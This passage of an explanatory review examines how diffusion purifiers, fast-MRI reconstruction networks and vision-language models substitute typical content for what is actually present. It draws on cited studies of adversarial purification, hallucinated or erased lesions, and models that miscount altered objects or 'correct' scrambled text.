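Newer purifiers do better but are still far from perfect. On CIFAR-10, using the smaller of two classifiers, NADD's accuracy under attack was 59.5% in one standard test and 71.1% in another. The best adversarially trained classifier of that size scored 66.0% and 63.4%. An attacker can choose whichever method does more damage, so the fair comparison is between each defence's lower score, 59.5% for NADD and 63.4% for adversarial training, which favours adversarial training. On ImageNet, NADD's accuracy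 was 44.23% under attack and 76.23% on clean images, compared with 39.11% and 63.86% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. But the ImageNet comparison used only the test on which NADD scored higher on CIFAR-10, so its lead under attack may be smaller than it looks.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, purified ImageNet pictures by compressing and then restoring them. They compared two versions of the same compression model, one of which was better at inventing realistic details, such as the texture of leaves, to replace those lost in compression. Accuracy under attack was 34.5% with this version and 16.3% with the less realistic one. They argue that invented detail helps to hide the attack. But the restored picture would be a bad record of what was in front of the camera, since a viewer can't tell which details are real.

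### More typical, but further from the original

Nie and colleagues thought that their purified portraits matched the clean ones. Yuezhang and Wei measured the match on CIFAR-10 images and found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals. The average distance rose from 1.077 to 3.641. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, that is an increase from about 5 brightness levels per value to 17. A standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Purification also increased the distance on ImageNet and when the researchers replaced the attack with random noise.

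The purifier made each image a less accurate copy of its original, but as a group, the purified images resembled the set of clean images more closely than the attacked ones had.

Yuezhang and Wei estimate that the purifier's own randomness affected its outputs about 170 times as much as small differences between the inputs did. When they fixed the randomness, a cluster of slightly different inputs shrank to about a quarter of its original radius. Two photographs that differ only by a faint mark could therefore come out almost the same, whether the mark is an attack or a scratch. The shrinkage mainly affects changes that lead away from normal images, and changes from one normal image to another largely survive.

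In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that purifiers seldom reverse a change and more often redirect it into smooth, consistent regions. They added five patterns of random noise to an image, purified each version, and compared the results with the purified original. The output hardly changed at some pixels, but at many more it shifted in the same direction every time, whether the noise had made the pixel brighter or darker. Diffusion purifiers also made noticeable, structured changes to clean images, whereas simple filters and JPEG compression stayed closer to the input.

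Some of those consistent shifts could be due to chance. The researchers used the same purified original, an average of ten runs, in all five comparisons. If that average was too dark at some pixel, all five outputs would look brighter there. The method also compares outputs with the purified original, so it doesn't measure how close they are to the unpurified one. Yuezhang and Wei's distances are better evidence that purification doesn't restore the original.

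### Harmless but unfamiliar images

The accuracy figures don't cover objects from no known class, because every image in those tests has a correct label that the classifier could give. With the earlier training data of −1 and +1, an ideal purifier at σ = 0.5 would turn a 3 into +1 almost every time and a 0 into either value at random. Running it several times would therefore expose the 0, whose class would keep changing, but not the 3.

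Trained networks don't follow the ideal so strictly, and the noise may be too weak to change a whole object. In Sclocchi and colleagues' experiment, photographs changed class about halfway through the noise schedule, whereas DiffPure adds noise only up to 15% of the schedule on ImageNet. An unfamiliar object might therefore keep its overall shape but acquire some familiar details. However, those photographs showed known classes, and an object the diffusion model has never seen may change with less noise. A direct test would be to purify pictures of unknown objects and count how often people then mistake them for a known class.

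The portrait experiment comes close to testing this, because glasses are harmless and uncommon in celebrity photographs. DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 94% combines portraits with and without glasses. If one person in twenty wore glasses, a purifier that erased every pair could still reach 95% accuracy. Nothing in the result suggests that DiffPure did this, but only separate figures for the people with glasses could rule it out.

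### Keeping the original

MagNet's detector rejects any image whose reconstruction error is above a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many normal images they are willing to reject. MagNet can also compare the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction, because a small repair to an attacked image may change the output considerably. A picture with no digit would ideally fail one of these checks and be rejected, whereas DiffPure would pass a purified version to the classifier, which would have to label it as a digit.

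MagNet's advantage depends on the autoencoder failing to copy the unfamiliar image, but autoencoders sometimes copy anomalies very well. Attackers who know the detector can also design inputs to get past it. Most harmless unfamiliar images don't come from an attacker, though, so the detector may still be useful for noticing them even if it does poorly against a well-informed attacker.

Measuring how far an image moved would be harder with DiffPure. Different runs on one clean image land about 3.3 from their average, three times the size of the attack in Yuezhang and Wei's test. A single run could therefore move a clean image further than the attack did. An engineer could average several runs, or compare the classifier's outputs before and after purification, as MagNet does. Both options require the system to keep the original image until the check is done.

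### Is most of the removed content noise or attack?

The case for purification is that an attack consists of small, local changes, while the content that matters is larger and survives. Accuracy on clean images partly supports this. Wang and colleagues used DiffPure to purify photographs that an unprotected classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier still got 95.2% right, so the purifier usually left enough of the object to identify it.

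The distances on CIFAR-10 don't support the claim that most of the change is the removal of an attack. The attacked image is 1.077 from the clean original and the purified image is 3.641 from it, so the purifier must move the image by at least 2.56, more than twice the size of the attack. Much of that movement may be harmless redrawing of texture, but the purifier could also erase a small, local detail such as a bamboo stick or a scratch. A classifier that only has to recognize the panda will score just as well without the stick.

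Purifying every image can also add more errors than it prevents when attacks are rare. In Wang and colleagues' test, DiffPure made the classifier mislabel 4.8% of the unattacked photographs it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Without a purifier, the ordinary attack always succeeded, and the attack designed to survive purification succeeded 87.6% of the time. Given DiffPure's failure rates under the same two attacks, purification reduces total errors only if at least about 5% of images have been altered by the ordinary attack, or about 17% by the one designed to survive purification. An engineer may accept the extra errors if a successful attack would be much more harmful than an ordinary mistake.

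Some of the small changes that purifiers remove protect the image's owner. Artists and photographers can add nearly invisible marks to their pictures that disrupt AI editing tools. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six ways of adding such marks on 2,100 editing tasks. Their best purification method brought edits of the marked pictures closer to edits of the unmarked originals, reducing the mean squared difference by roughly half to three quarters. The marks are an attack on the editing tool, but the owner added them deliberately, and the purifier removes them without any information about who added them or why.

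## What can a reconstructed medical scan leave out?

A fast MRI scan saves time by skipping some measurements, and software fills the gaps based on what bodies usually look like. If a patient's lesion shows up mainly in the skipped measurements, the finished image may leave it out. There is also no complete original to check the image against, as there can be when someone purifies a picture.

### What a fast scan skips

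An MRI scanner measures how strongly different wave patterns, from coarse to fine, are present in a slice of tissue. These measurements fill a grid called *k-space*, and a standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, turns a full grid into an image. The scanner fills the grid line by line at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines, as Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*. At fourfold acceleration, written 4×, the scanner collects a quarter of the lines.

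Many different images can fit such incomplete data. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, write the choice among them as

m* = argmin ‖d − Am‖² + λΨ(m)

where *d* is the measured data, *m* is a candidate image and *Am* is what the scanner would have measured if *m* were the patient. The first term penalises a mismatch with the data. The second penalises implausible images, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. In older methods, experts write the rules for plausibility, for example that an image should be easy to compress. Newer methods learn them from earlier scans. When the tutorial compares several methods on one brain scan, a trained network removes artifacts best but also adds a few subtle synthetic features.

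### The null space

If a scanner measures only the average of a two-pixel image, and that average is 5, the true image could be (5, 5), (2, 8) or any other pair that adds up to 10. All of these pairs fit the measurement equally well, so the prior determines which one is reconstructed.

The *null space* is the set of changes to an image that leave every measurement the same, or all *v* for which *Av* = 0. In this example it contains every pair (t, −t), because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't affect the average. Adding (−3, 3) to (5, 5) gives (2, 8). *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes anything in the null space as invisible to the imaging system.

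Suppose 99% of the training images with an average of 5 were (5, 5) and 1% were (2, 8), where the 8 is a small bright lesion. A model trained with squared error returns the weighted average, (4.97, 5.03), and an ideal sampler returns (5, 5) in 99% of runs. In the earlier denoising example, a rare image could be recovered at low noise because it matched the input best. Here both images match the input perfectly, so the lesion's probability stays at 1% however precise the scanner is.

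Real scans are less extreme. Most scanners have several receiver coils, and because each measures the body from a different position, their combined signals recover part of what the scanner skipped. Most lesions also leave some trace in the lines the scanner did collect. The risk of omission is greatest for a lesion whose trace is so faint that it could be mistaken for noise.

### Why checking against the measurements is not enough

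Engineers often check a reconstruction by calculating the measurements it would have produced and comparing them with the scanner's real data. In the two-pixel example, an output of (6, 6) fails this check because its average is 6 rather than the measured 5. But if the true values are (2, 8), an output of (5, 5) passes with no mismatch. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that the check misses any change within the null space, whether it erases a lesion or adds a false blood vessel. Faster scans have larger null spaces, so passing the check is weaker evidence that the image is correct.

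In a fast scan, the residual compares the reconstruction only with what the scanner measured, not with a complete photograph as in factory inspection. Bhadra and colleagues' method splits a reconstruction's error into a measured part and a null-space part, which the scanner's measurements don't capture. Researchers can calculate the measured part from the scanner's data, but they need the true image to calculate the null-space part. They can therefore use the full method only in experiments where they start with complete data and discard some of it.

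In one such experiment, Bhadra and colleagues simulated 3× scans and used a network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. On new adult scans, the network made smaller null-space errors than two methods that had not learned from other scans. On scans of children with epilepsy, the network's errors looked about as large as those of the other two methods, and it produced false structures. The children's images also came from different scanners, so the patients' age may not be the only reason.

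Some designs let a network change only the null-space part of an image. This guarantees that the output still fits the data, but the prior still determines everything in the null space. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) note that this restriction also prevents the network from removing measurement noise.

### A limit on every method

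Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, calculate how large these errors must be. They define the *feasible set* of a measurement as all the realistic images that fit it to within the noise. In the two-pixel example, the set contains (5, 5) and (2, 8), which are about 4.2 apart. A method that receives only the average must give both patients the same answer, so for at least one of them it will be wrong by at least half that distance, or 2.1. Answering (3.5, 6.5) would limit the error to 2.1 for both, but that image doesn't look like either patient's true image.

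They also prove that when the feasible set contains more than one image, a method whose outputs always look realistic, fit the data and hardly vary between runs must add or remove some detail for at least one possible patient. Better training can't remove this limit, but better measurements can shrink the feasible set. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a hospital's patients would be affected.

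In an experiment with handwritten digits, researchers trained networks to restore digits from small, blurred versions, and left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, no two digits had the same blurred version, and the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the kinds it had never seen. With noise, the networks made errors, such as turning a 4 into a 9, and more noise led to more errors. The networks therefore replaced unfamiliar digits only when noise made the measurement ambiguous.

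### Planting a lesion

To test whether a method loses lesions, researchers can add one to a complete scan and calculate what a faster scan would have measured. They then reconstruct the image from those measurements and look for the lesion. They know it should be there, and they can vary its size, brightness and position.

Iagaru and colleagues use a stricter version to test whether the measurements could reveal the lesion at all. They copy a detail from another scan, keep only the part that lies in the null space, and blend it into the image. If the result still looks realistic, the same scanner data could come from a patient with the detail or one without it. If the detail comes out badly distorted, the data contain evidence of it, and a reconstruction that fits the data can't miss it completely.

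The researchers tested this on brain images at a simulated 8×. A pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac in a small gland deep in the brain, still looked real when they kept only its null-space part, which the measurements don't capture. The network's reconstruction did not show the cyst. A mass from another scan changed visibly when they did the same to it, because the measurements had captured a considerable part of it.

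These examples show that a very fast scan can lose a cyst, but not how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately removed the part of the cyst that the scanner could detect. The researchers also simulated a single-coil scanner, a setting that Muckley and colleagues had dropped from their competition because it was too far from clinical practice.

Iagaru and colleagues also propose an automatic test, which searches a collection of images for two very different ones that fit the same measurement. The test found no such pair among more than 16,500 brain slices, because even the closest pairs differed by more than noise could explain. This is weak evidence of safety, since the collection contains only a tiny fraction of all possible brains.

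### When pathology vanished or appeared

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) describes an extreme example. Its models turned FLAIR MRI images of the brain into T1 images, which show the same tissue with different contrast. The researchers trained 33 models, one for each combination of three training methods and 11 shares of tumour images in the training data, from 0% to 100%. They tested each model on 300 new slices, 53% of which contained a tumour. A classifier with 80% accuracy stood in for a doctor and judged whether each converted image showed a tumour.

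The composition of the training data had the strongest effect on CycleGAN, a method that learns from two unmatched collections of images. When all its T1 examples were healthy, it removed tumours, and when they all contained tumours, it added them to healthy brains. As the share of T1 examples with tumours rose, the classifier found more tumours in the converted images. CycleGAN training also requires that the network can convert each image back, but this didn't prevent the errors. Cohen and colleagues note that a network can meet this requirement by hiding information about the original in the converted image.

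The simplest of the three methods, which learned from matched pairs and penalised the error at each pixel, was the least affected. It clearly failed on tumours only when its training data contained none. The researchers call their demonstration a caricature, and few developers would train on only healthy or only diseased patients. Still, even a large training set can contain no examples of a rare disease, which is the condition under which this method failed.

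In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, eight groups submitted 19 entries for image reconstruction, and six radiologists compared the finalists' images of 18 cases with images from complete scans. Muckley and colleagues report that some models turned an abnormality into a more normal structure, such as a blood vessel or a *sulcus*, a groove in the brain's surface. One model added a false vessel to a 4× scan, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. At 8×, another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edges of a mass.

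At 4×, the radiologists sometimes could not find any important difference between the three best methods. At 8×, several said that none of the images would be acceptable. Entrants also had to reconstruct scans from two manufacturers whose scans were not in the training data. Many models performed poorly on one manufacturer's scans because its files stored the raw data differently, even though the scanners worked similarly. The challenge gives good evidence that these errors occur in strong methods, but the organisers did not measure how often.

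Similar errors have appeared in patients' scans. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of a reconstruction product called Deep Resolve Boost. Its accelerated images were of good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts. Most artifacts don't look like disease, but in two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for it. Other images from the same examinations confirmed that there was no lesion. Granstedt and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which deep-learning reconstruction added false cartilage damage to a joint scan.

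### Several images from one scan

Since many images fit the same data, a doctor could look at more than one, but running a sampler several times may not help much. In the two-pixel example, there is about a 90% chance that all ten of ten runs would return (5, 5). In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) therefore deliberately search for different images.

The method starts from an ordinary reconstruction. A detection network proposes regions that might show a pathology, or a doctor marks a suspicious area. The program then alters those regions to make the images as different as possible, measured by the network's internal features rather than pixels. After each change, it restores the measured data and keeps the new image within a set distance of the first reconstruction. Each new image takes about three seconds, while some diffusion models need several minutes.

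The researchers tested sets of three images on expert-labeled knee scans, using two diffusion models and E2E-VarNet, a widely used reconstruction network. They compared these sets with a single reconstruction from each model and with three ordinary ones. A separate object detector searched all the images for pathologies.

With all three models, the detector found more of the labelled pathologies in the deliberately varied images than in either a single reconstruction or three ordinary ones. Its mean average precision, which also accounts for false alarms, was similar or better. In one knee, the first reconstruction had smoothed away a severe ligament sprain that was visible in an alternative image.

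The study is about small, rare pathologies, but the researchers tested only the ten most common classes in the dataset because the others had too few examples. No doctors took part in the evaluation. For the version where a doctor marks the suspicious area, the researchers simulated the marks by shifting and resizing the correct boxes, which gave the method a strong hint. The automatic version still found more pathologies without this hint, so its result is better evidence.

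A lesion that appears in only one of the three images is a possibility that the measurements don't rule out. It doesn't have a one-in-three chance of being real, because the images are not random samples. Morshuis and colleagues suggest that a doctor who notices such a disagreement between the images could order more measurements.

### How a good score can hide a lost lesion

Researchers usually score a reconstruction by comparing it with the image from a complete scan. A common score, the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), depends on the squared error averaged over the whole image, and its unit is the decibel (dB). A lesion occupies so little of the brain that losing it hardly affects the average. Mai and colleagues calculate the drop in PSNR as

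10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

where *f* is the lesion's share of the brain's volume and *r* is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere.

A small infarct, an area of tissue killed by a stroke, might have a volume of 100 mm³, the same as a sphere about 6 mm across. It would fill a fraction *f* of about 0.00007 of a 1.4-litre brain. If we assume that erasing it makes the squared error there 100 times as large as elsewhere, PSNR falls by only 0.03 dB, and researchers usually report PSNR to two decimal places. A ratio of 1,000 would lower PSNR by about 0.3 dB, but slightly less noise in the rest of the image could cancel even that.

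The fastMRI challenge ranked its entries by another score, *structural similarity* (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and averages the results, with 1 for a perfect match. Images with false structures still scored highly. Yet one team lost about 0.3 points because its model made the air around the head almost black, a difference with no clinical importance.

SSIM was still useful for ranking the methods. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the radiologists' best rating. But one of the three images would have the highest SSIM even if all of them were missing the lesion.

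Few studies collect the data needed to compare such scores with doctors' judgments. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both a quality score and a reader's assessment of the same data. Among studies of generative models, 39% mentioned invented structures or unstable results, but only 11% had a reader assess the images. None of the 263 tested its method on a dataset assembled for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain, so a model could do well on all the usual benchmarks without anyone checking whether it preserves such lesions.

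These counts are minimums because the reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and index terms. The review measures how researchers evaluate these methods and doesn't measure how often the methods lose lesions.

### Evidence that diagnoses survive

Shorter scans let more patients use the scanner and give each patient less time to move and blur the image. Studies with human readers suggest that moderate acceleration usually preserves the diagnosis. According to Muckley and colleagues, an earlier study had found that doctors could use knee images reconstructed by machine learning from scans accelerated fourfold interchangeably with standard ones.

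Mai and colleagues describe two brain-scan studies. In one, 66 patients had a two-minute examination with machine-learning reconstruction and a standard ten-minute one. Two neuroradiologists, who didn't know which was which, agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 cases. They rated the overall diagnostic quality about the same, but preferred the fast images for their fewer motion artifacts and the standard ones for their lower noise and distortion. In the other, readers considered 65 of 69 scans good enough for possible use in screening at accelerations of up to 14×, although a full diagnosis required slower scans.

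The one disagreement in the first study involved a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke and was harder to see on the fast scan. The network may not have been the cause, since the fast scan also used thicker slices (5 mm instead of 4 mm), which can hide small lesions. One disagreement in 66 is statistically compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 8%. Most diagnoses don't depend on a spot this small, so good agreement on the main diagnosis is only weak evidence that fast scans preserve such spots.

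### What regulators' scientists propose

Granstedt and colleagues propose defining a hallucination in a medical device as an error that looks plausible to the person or program using the output. It is *impactful* if it makes the device worse at its task and *benign* if it doesn't. Streaks from an older scanner are not hallucinations under this definition, because a radiologist recognizes them and knows where they come from. In one of their examples, a network sharpened a low-resolution CT scan and added two loops of bowel and some marks resembling plaque. These additions became obvious only when the scan was compared with an image made from the complete data.

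Because of this difference, they argue, a device that makes fewer harmful errors could still lead to worse outcomes for patients if doctors notice fewer of those errors. They recommend testing whether readers or programs can detect, classify and measure disease in reconstructed images of patients whose diagnosis is known from later follow-up. They also recommend testing a device on each of its intended tasks, since improving its performance on one may worsen it on another. They accept that an imperfect device can be useful if it improves on current care.

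Mai and colleagues also want measurements focused on the lesion. They ask researchers to report readers' assessments alongside quality scores and to treat performance on unfamiliar scanners as a main result. They recommend inspecting the null-space part of each image too, because everything in it comes from the prior. To isolate that part, a hospital would need the raw measurements and each coil's sensitivity, which the reconstruction software built into commercial scanners does not export.

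## Do vision-language models report what is there or what is usual?

A vision-language model, which combines an image encoder with a language model, can describe what similar pictures usually show instead of what this one shows. It normally receives the whole picture, whereas a reconstruction from a fast MRI scan may leave out a detail because the scanner never measured it. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives the example of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. A model may answer "parrot" because pirates are usually shown with parrots, and the wrong answer will be as fluent as the right one would have been. The default answer depends on what the model recognizes in the picture, while simpler networks can drift toward the same default for every unfamiliar input.

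### Reading altered words

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn images of pages into text, mostly transcribe one character after another, whereas a vision-language model's output also depends on which words are likely. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models correct text they should copy. Their test, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean.

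The researchers changed about 5% of the characters on each page. They shuffled letters inside a word ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), or replaced them at random ("xkpmewqi"). They then rendered the altered pages as clean, legible images, so the correct transcription includes every misspelling. On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for two traditional OCR programs, 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in OCR, and 6.9 points for general-purpose ones.

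When a system got a scrambled English word wrong, the researchers checked whether it had written the original word instead. This was true of 0% of the errors for traditional OCR and Gemini-3-Flash, 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in documents. The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but they are shares of the errors, and errors were rare. Multiplying each figure by the system's error rate shows roughly how many scrambled words it silently restored:

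| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | about 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | about 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | about 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | about 4.8% |

Even the worst of these systems copied about nine scrambled words in ten correctly. But nothing in the transcript marks the words they restored.

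The alterations also caused errors in unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on these words was 7.3 times its rate on clean pages, while Gemini-3-Flash's was 1.2 times its clean-page rate. On an average page with about 44 scrambled words and 555 intact ones, Qwen3.5-4B got one or two of the scrambled words wrong and about twelve of the intact ones, compared with two on a clean page. These errors include omitted words, so some may come from skipped text rather than rewriting.

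### Counting altered parts

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested the same tendency with pictures. They used an image generator to make a normal picture of something familiar, then changed the number of one of its parts. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. People checked all 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The researchers asked 16 models to choose the right count from four options, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

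The models' mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each human answer was a majority vote of 25 screened participants, which is more reliable than one person's answer. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of altered images and another wrong count for 11.4%, so about 77% of their errors on these images were the usual count.

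The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual count for 64–67% of images with parts removed and 22–36% of images with parts added. Accuracy on altered images also varied by subject. It was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures but 82% for buildings, probably because ordinary houses differ in their number of chimneys, while ordinary insects all have six legs.

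An earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), found a larger drop. It tested five models on altered animals, logos, flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, but averaged 17% on the altered ones and gave the answer that fit the usual version 76% of the time. They were right about animals with an extra leg only 2% of the time.

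### Are the models just bad at counting and reading?

A model that detects visual details poorly would also fail these tests. If it misses a dog's fifth leg, it will answer "four", which is also the usual count. The large share of such answers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models rely on prior expectations, at least when the altered count differs from the usual count by only one.

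Still, several results are hard to explain by poor counting alone. One of the three wrong options in CounterCount is the usual count, so random errors would land on it a third of the time, but 77% of the errors did. The share was still about 74% when the models had to write the number themselves. Accuracy was also low when the right answer was zero or one, mostly because those images had parts removed, even though small numbers should be the easiest to count.

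Vo and colleagues also changed classic optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, for example by making two circles really differ in size. The models scored 24% on yes-or-no questions about these images, where guessing would score 50%. Poor perception alone would not push them below chance, although a general tendency to answer "yes" could contribute.

But counting ability also matters. Accuracy on CounterCount's altered images was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. In Vo and colleagues' test, two models trained to count averaged 36%, about twice the score of the five general models. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the test are hard for people too.

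Removing the background from the pictures gives the clearest evidence that both explanations are partly right. When Vo and colleagues did this, the five models gave the expected answer in 35% of cases instead of 76%. But accuracy rose only from 17% to 38%, and other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. The background had cued the models to give the expected answer, which hid some of their weakness at counting.

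Reading follows a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. It read 96% of normal words correctly but only 76% of random strings, even though there was no familiar word to correct them to. Its accuracy on normal text therefore seems to come partly from knowing which words exist. They also had models find ten-character product codes in 150 real business documents. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35% on a measure that penalizes both missed and false codes. A traditional OCR program that passed its transcript to a language model scored 96%.

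### Altered puzzles

Text-only puzzles rule out misperception as an explanation, because the model receives every word exactly. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the story makes sense without a trick. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

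The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them compared with 50.5% of the real ones. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but having memorised it made them less likely to solve an altered version. None of the models used extended reasoning, so they may score higher with it.

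*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) had reported a similar pattern in 11 language models, which were nearly perfect on well-known puzzles but much worse on altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles.

### When the image loses to the expectation

Vankadaru and DuTell measured what tips a model toward one answer or the other. They used pictures that contradict a common expectation, like the pirate with the eagle, and kept only those where the model gave the expected answer when it had no picture. On clear pictures, eleven open models followed the image 64–82% of the time. The researchers then added blur or noise and fitted the formula

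log(p / (1 − p)) = a log τ − bπ + c

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the image's answer and *τ* is the clarity of the image. Clarity is 1 for a clean image and 1/(1 + σ²) for one with blur of width σ. The strength of the expectation, π, is how strongly the model prefers the usual answer without the picture. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how much each factor matters, and *c* is a constant.

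For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *a* is 0.31, and the model follows the image for about 73% of clean pictures. A blur with σ = 7 lowers τ to 1/50, which multiplies the odds of following the image by 50^−0.31, or about 0.3, and reduces the share from 73% to about 45%. Since *b* is 0.22, an expectation stronger by 2 units would reduce the share for clean pictures from 73% to about 64%.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the evidence and the prior each add to the log odds, as they did for the denoiser choosing between −1 and +1. Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the models weigh the two correctly. The formula also explains only 3–10% of the variation between answers, so it describes a tendency but can't predict a particular mistake.

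For ten of the eleven models, turning only the unexpected object grey weakened the preference for the answer that matched the image more than turning everything else grey. A small patch of blur or glare over that object could therefore be enough to make a model report the usual object instead.

### Evidence that the models have but don't use

Lee and colleagues studied when Qwen3-VL-4B restores altered words to their original spelling. In their test with highlighted words, the model restored 4.9% of scrambled words, 6.0% of words with lookalike letters and none of the random strings. They also compared the last layer's output for each scrambled word with its output for the original, and 19 of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored were in the quarter with the smallest difference. The model restored 8–10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more, probably because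 scrambling a long word changes more of it.

So the model rewrites an altered word when the word leaves the network in nearly the same state as the original would. This almost restates the outcome, though, since the last layer largely determines which word the model writes. The model's *attention*, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation, is more informative. At several layers the model put more attention on a scrambled word than on the original, so the rewriting doesn't seem to come from ignoring that part of the page.

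For counting, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders. It identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy, so the information was present before the language model processed that output. But the classifier had the advantage of being trained only for that question, and it may also have picked up traces of the image editing.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives a more direct sign that both answers can be available at once. When shown a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, a model gives the colour in the picture if asked what colour the object is "here" and the normal colour if asked what colour it "usually" is.

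Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B put 35% more attention on the altered parts of an image when it counted correctly than when it failed. They then increased attention to those parts in 14 open models to make them use the evidence, which raised mean accuracy on altered images by 3.3 points. This was a best case, because they gave the program the locations of the parts and picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

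Vankadaru and DuTell traced how evidence from the image reaches the point where the model produces its answer. The evidence arrives between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, and a few *attention heads*, small units that move information between parts of the input, write it into the answer. Switching off 20 of these heads reversed 4–25% of the correct, image-based answers in most models. Tripling the heads' effect recovered 12–33% of the answers that expectation had overridden, but it also made some correct answers wrong on a second set of pictures.

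These experiments support the claim that the model contains some of the right evidence, which a separate detector reading its internal features might find. They don't show that all of this evidence is usable, since boosting attention closed less than a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered images, and most overridden answers stayed wrong even with the stronger heads.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

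Warning a model that an image may be unusual helps a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the 16 models that some images were altered and instructed them to count only what was visible, mean accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%. Human accuracy hardly changed, since people were already counting what was visible.

Warnings helped more with reading. Lee and colleagues warned two models that a page might contain scrambled words and told them not to correct anything. This reduced the errors added by scrambling from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.5 to 1.0 for Qwen3.5-4B. But the warning also increased errors on clean pages, from 0.3% to 0.7% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

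Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on CounterCount's altered images by 3.8 points, averaged over two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. In Vo and colleagues' test, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. The extra reasoning may not have caused the decline, because models may reason longer about harder questions. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge images gained only 1.9 points, partly because it used its tools on fewer than a third of the questions. Lee and colleagues also switched on reasoning for transcription, but neither model produced substantial reasoning, so their result is weak evidence about whether it would help.

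### Newer models

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) adds results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a different set of altered images. Giving models the normal and altered images together helped many of them, but only partly. The accuracy figures so far are:

| Source | Models | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Mean of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | 100% | 17.1% |
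| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Mean of 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

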